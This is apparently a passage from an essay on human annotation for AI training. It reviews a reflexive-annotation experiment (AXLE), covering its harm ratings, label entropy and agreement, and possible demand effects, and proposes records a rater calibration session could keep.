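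Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study can't show how many people would have changed their minds after just rereading the text. Participants also listed their identities before they judged anything, and may have looked for connections between their identities and their judgments because the task called for them. Wu's choice blindness experiment showed that people can sincerely give reasons that played no part in their choice. The study is better evidence that raters can find a new consideration when prompted than that they can report what originally influenced their judgment.

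### Recalling experience before rating

A later experiment did include a comparison group. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tested whether people judge differently after recalling relevant experience. In their method, AXLE, annotators read a short scene, such as a heated town meeting about housing for migrants, and answered up to five questions from a language model about their own lives. The model then turned their answers into a first-person story, which they could reread while rating.

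The 104 annotators judged synthetic social media posts, not AI answers. Each rated ten of the 30 posts for harm on a five-point scale and wrote at least 50 words of explanation. The researchers had chosen posts that people with different backgrounds would probably understand differently, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Sixty annotators had the conversation first, and 44 went straight to the ratings.

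| | Without the conversation | With the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating (1–5) | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Relevance of own identity or experience (1–5) | 2.94 | 3.35 |
| Entropy of the labels for a post | 1.88 bits | 2.05 bits |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| Explanations grounded in the rater's own position | 20.8% | 50.8% |

Entropy measures how widely the labels are spread:

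H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of annotators who chose each label. H is 0 if everyone chooses the same label and 2.32 bits if all five labels are equally common, so opinions were already widely spread without the conversation. Estimates of entropy tend to be too low in small groups, and the group without the conversation was smaller for the posts about immigration. A rough correction for this removes only about 0.02 bits of the 0.17-bit difference.

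Alpha fell less consistently. It dropped for the sets of posts on religion and on gender but rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096, for the set on immigration, which more than half of the annotators had rated. All these values are close to chance agreement.

The last row of the table comes from a subsample of 24 people who wrote 240 explanations. The researchers counted an explanation as grounded in the rater's position if the rater mentioned a personal experience or group membership, or recognized a familiar line of argument. Two of the 12 people who had been through the conversation ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. Leaving these two people out would barely change the result, since about half of the other ten people's explanations were grounded in their own position.

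### Did the conversation suggest the answers?

Discussing discrimination may remind people of something they know, but it may also lead them to think the researchers expect them to find harm. Munir and colleagues accept that the higher harm ratings fit either explanation. They consider the greater spread of labels the main evidence against the second, because a perceived expectation should have pushed everyone the same way.

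That argument is stronger for some posts than for others. For posts about gender, the average harm rating hardly changed while entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, so annotators must have moved in opposite directions. For posts about religion, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 and the spread stayed about the same, which is what a hint would produce. But a hint could also increase the spread, because if people gather that their background ought to matter, those with different backgrounds may exaggerate in different directions.

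The explanations are even more open to suggestion, because annotators had just discussed their lives and could see a story about themselves on the screen. The researchers checked 12 of these stories and found that in five the model had added or changed something without support from the conversation. An annotator might therefore have judged posts based on an experience that the model had partly invented. A better comparison group would have an equally long conversation about something unrelated, such as cooking, and read a story based on that.

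Careless answers would also lower agreement. The researchers argue against this possibility because annotators who had been through the conversation wrote equally long explanations and didn't spend significantly less time on each post (198 seconds compared with 210). Having the same people rate the posts again a week later would be a better test, since they should be more likely to repeat an interpretation they hold than a careless answer.

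The experiment also shows that a method can reveal an assumption to researchers without revealing it to the rater. With the conversation, annotators cited their own lives more often, but only 16.7% of explanations acknowledged that different readers might understand the post differently, the same share as without the conversation. Gadamer would have expected this, because the conversation drew on what each person already knew and didn't present them with another interpretation.

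In AXLE, after the ratings, annotators in both groups saw up to three posts with other people's labels and explanations, then wrote about what in their own background had led them to a different reading. This resembles a calibration session, except that nobody decided which label was correct or had to change one. Of the 24 people whose replies the researchers analyzed, 13 explained the difference by their own position and six described a general way of reading. The researchers didn't collect new ratings afterwards, so it is unclear whether seeing the other readings affected anyone's judgment.

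### What a session would need to record

A developer who wants consistent labels should judge a session by whether raters apply the chosen interpretation to new answers. If the aim is instead to learn what raters assume, the session should be judged by whether it reveals their own interpretations, even if agreement falls. The lower alpha after AXLE's conversation is a success for that second aim, but it would be a failure in a prescriptive task.

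One session could serve both purposes if it asked two questions about each answer: which one do the guidelines favor, and which would you choose yourself? After the ruling on the Paris pair, the four raters might split 4–0 on the guidelines and still split 2–2 on their own preference. The developer could train on the 4–0 result and would know that half the raters would have preferred something else. To make sense of the two results, the session would have to keep several records:

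| Record | Use for consistent labels | Use for finding assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater's choice and reason before the comparison | Shows who needs training | Preserves the rater's reading before colleagues can influence it |
| Every reading raised in the discussion, with the number of raters who held it | Shows which cases the guidelines must cover | Preserves the readings that lost |
| The ruling, who made it and why | Tells later raters what to apply | Identifies whose assumption now determines the label |
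| Each rater's private answers to both questions after the ruling | Shows who can apply the ruling | Separates raters who changed their minds from those who only complied |
| Answers to new items a week later | Shows whether the training lasted | Shows whether the old reading has returned |

Schaekermann and colleagues' procedure already produces much of this, including labels from before and after the discussion, highlighted evidence, the sources of disagreement and the full chat. It doesn't include a ruling or a later test. Reflexive annotating would add the rater's background, but that information is sensitive, and combinations of details can identify a person. The developer may not need it, because a note such as "Assumes the user is a student" describes the rater's interpretation well enough to test without recording the rater's ethnicity or health.

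The new items should test the reasons that raters gave, since stated reasons are unreliable. If a rater defended the long answer about Paris by saying that the user might be a student, the developer can present the same two answers with a prompt stating that the user is filling in a form. If the rater's choice really depended on who the user was, the rater should now switch to the one-word answer. If the rater still chooses the long answer, the stated reason was at best incomplete, and the developer should look for another assumption, such as a belief that more information is always better.
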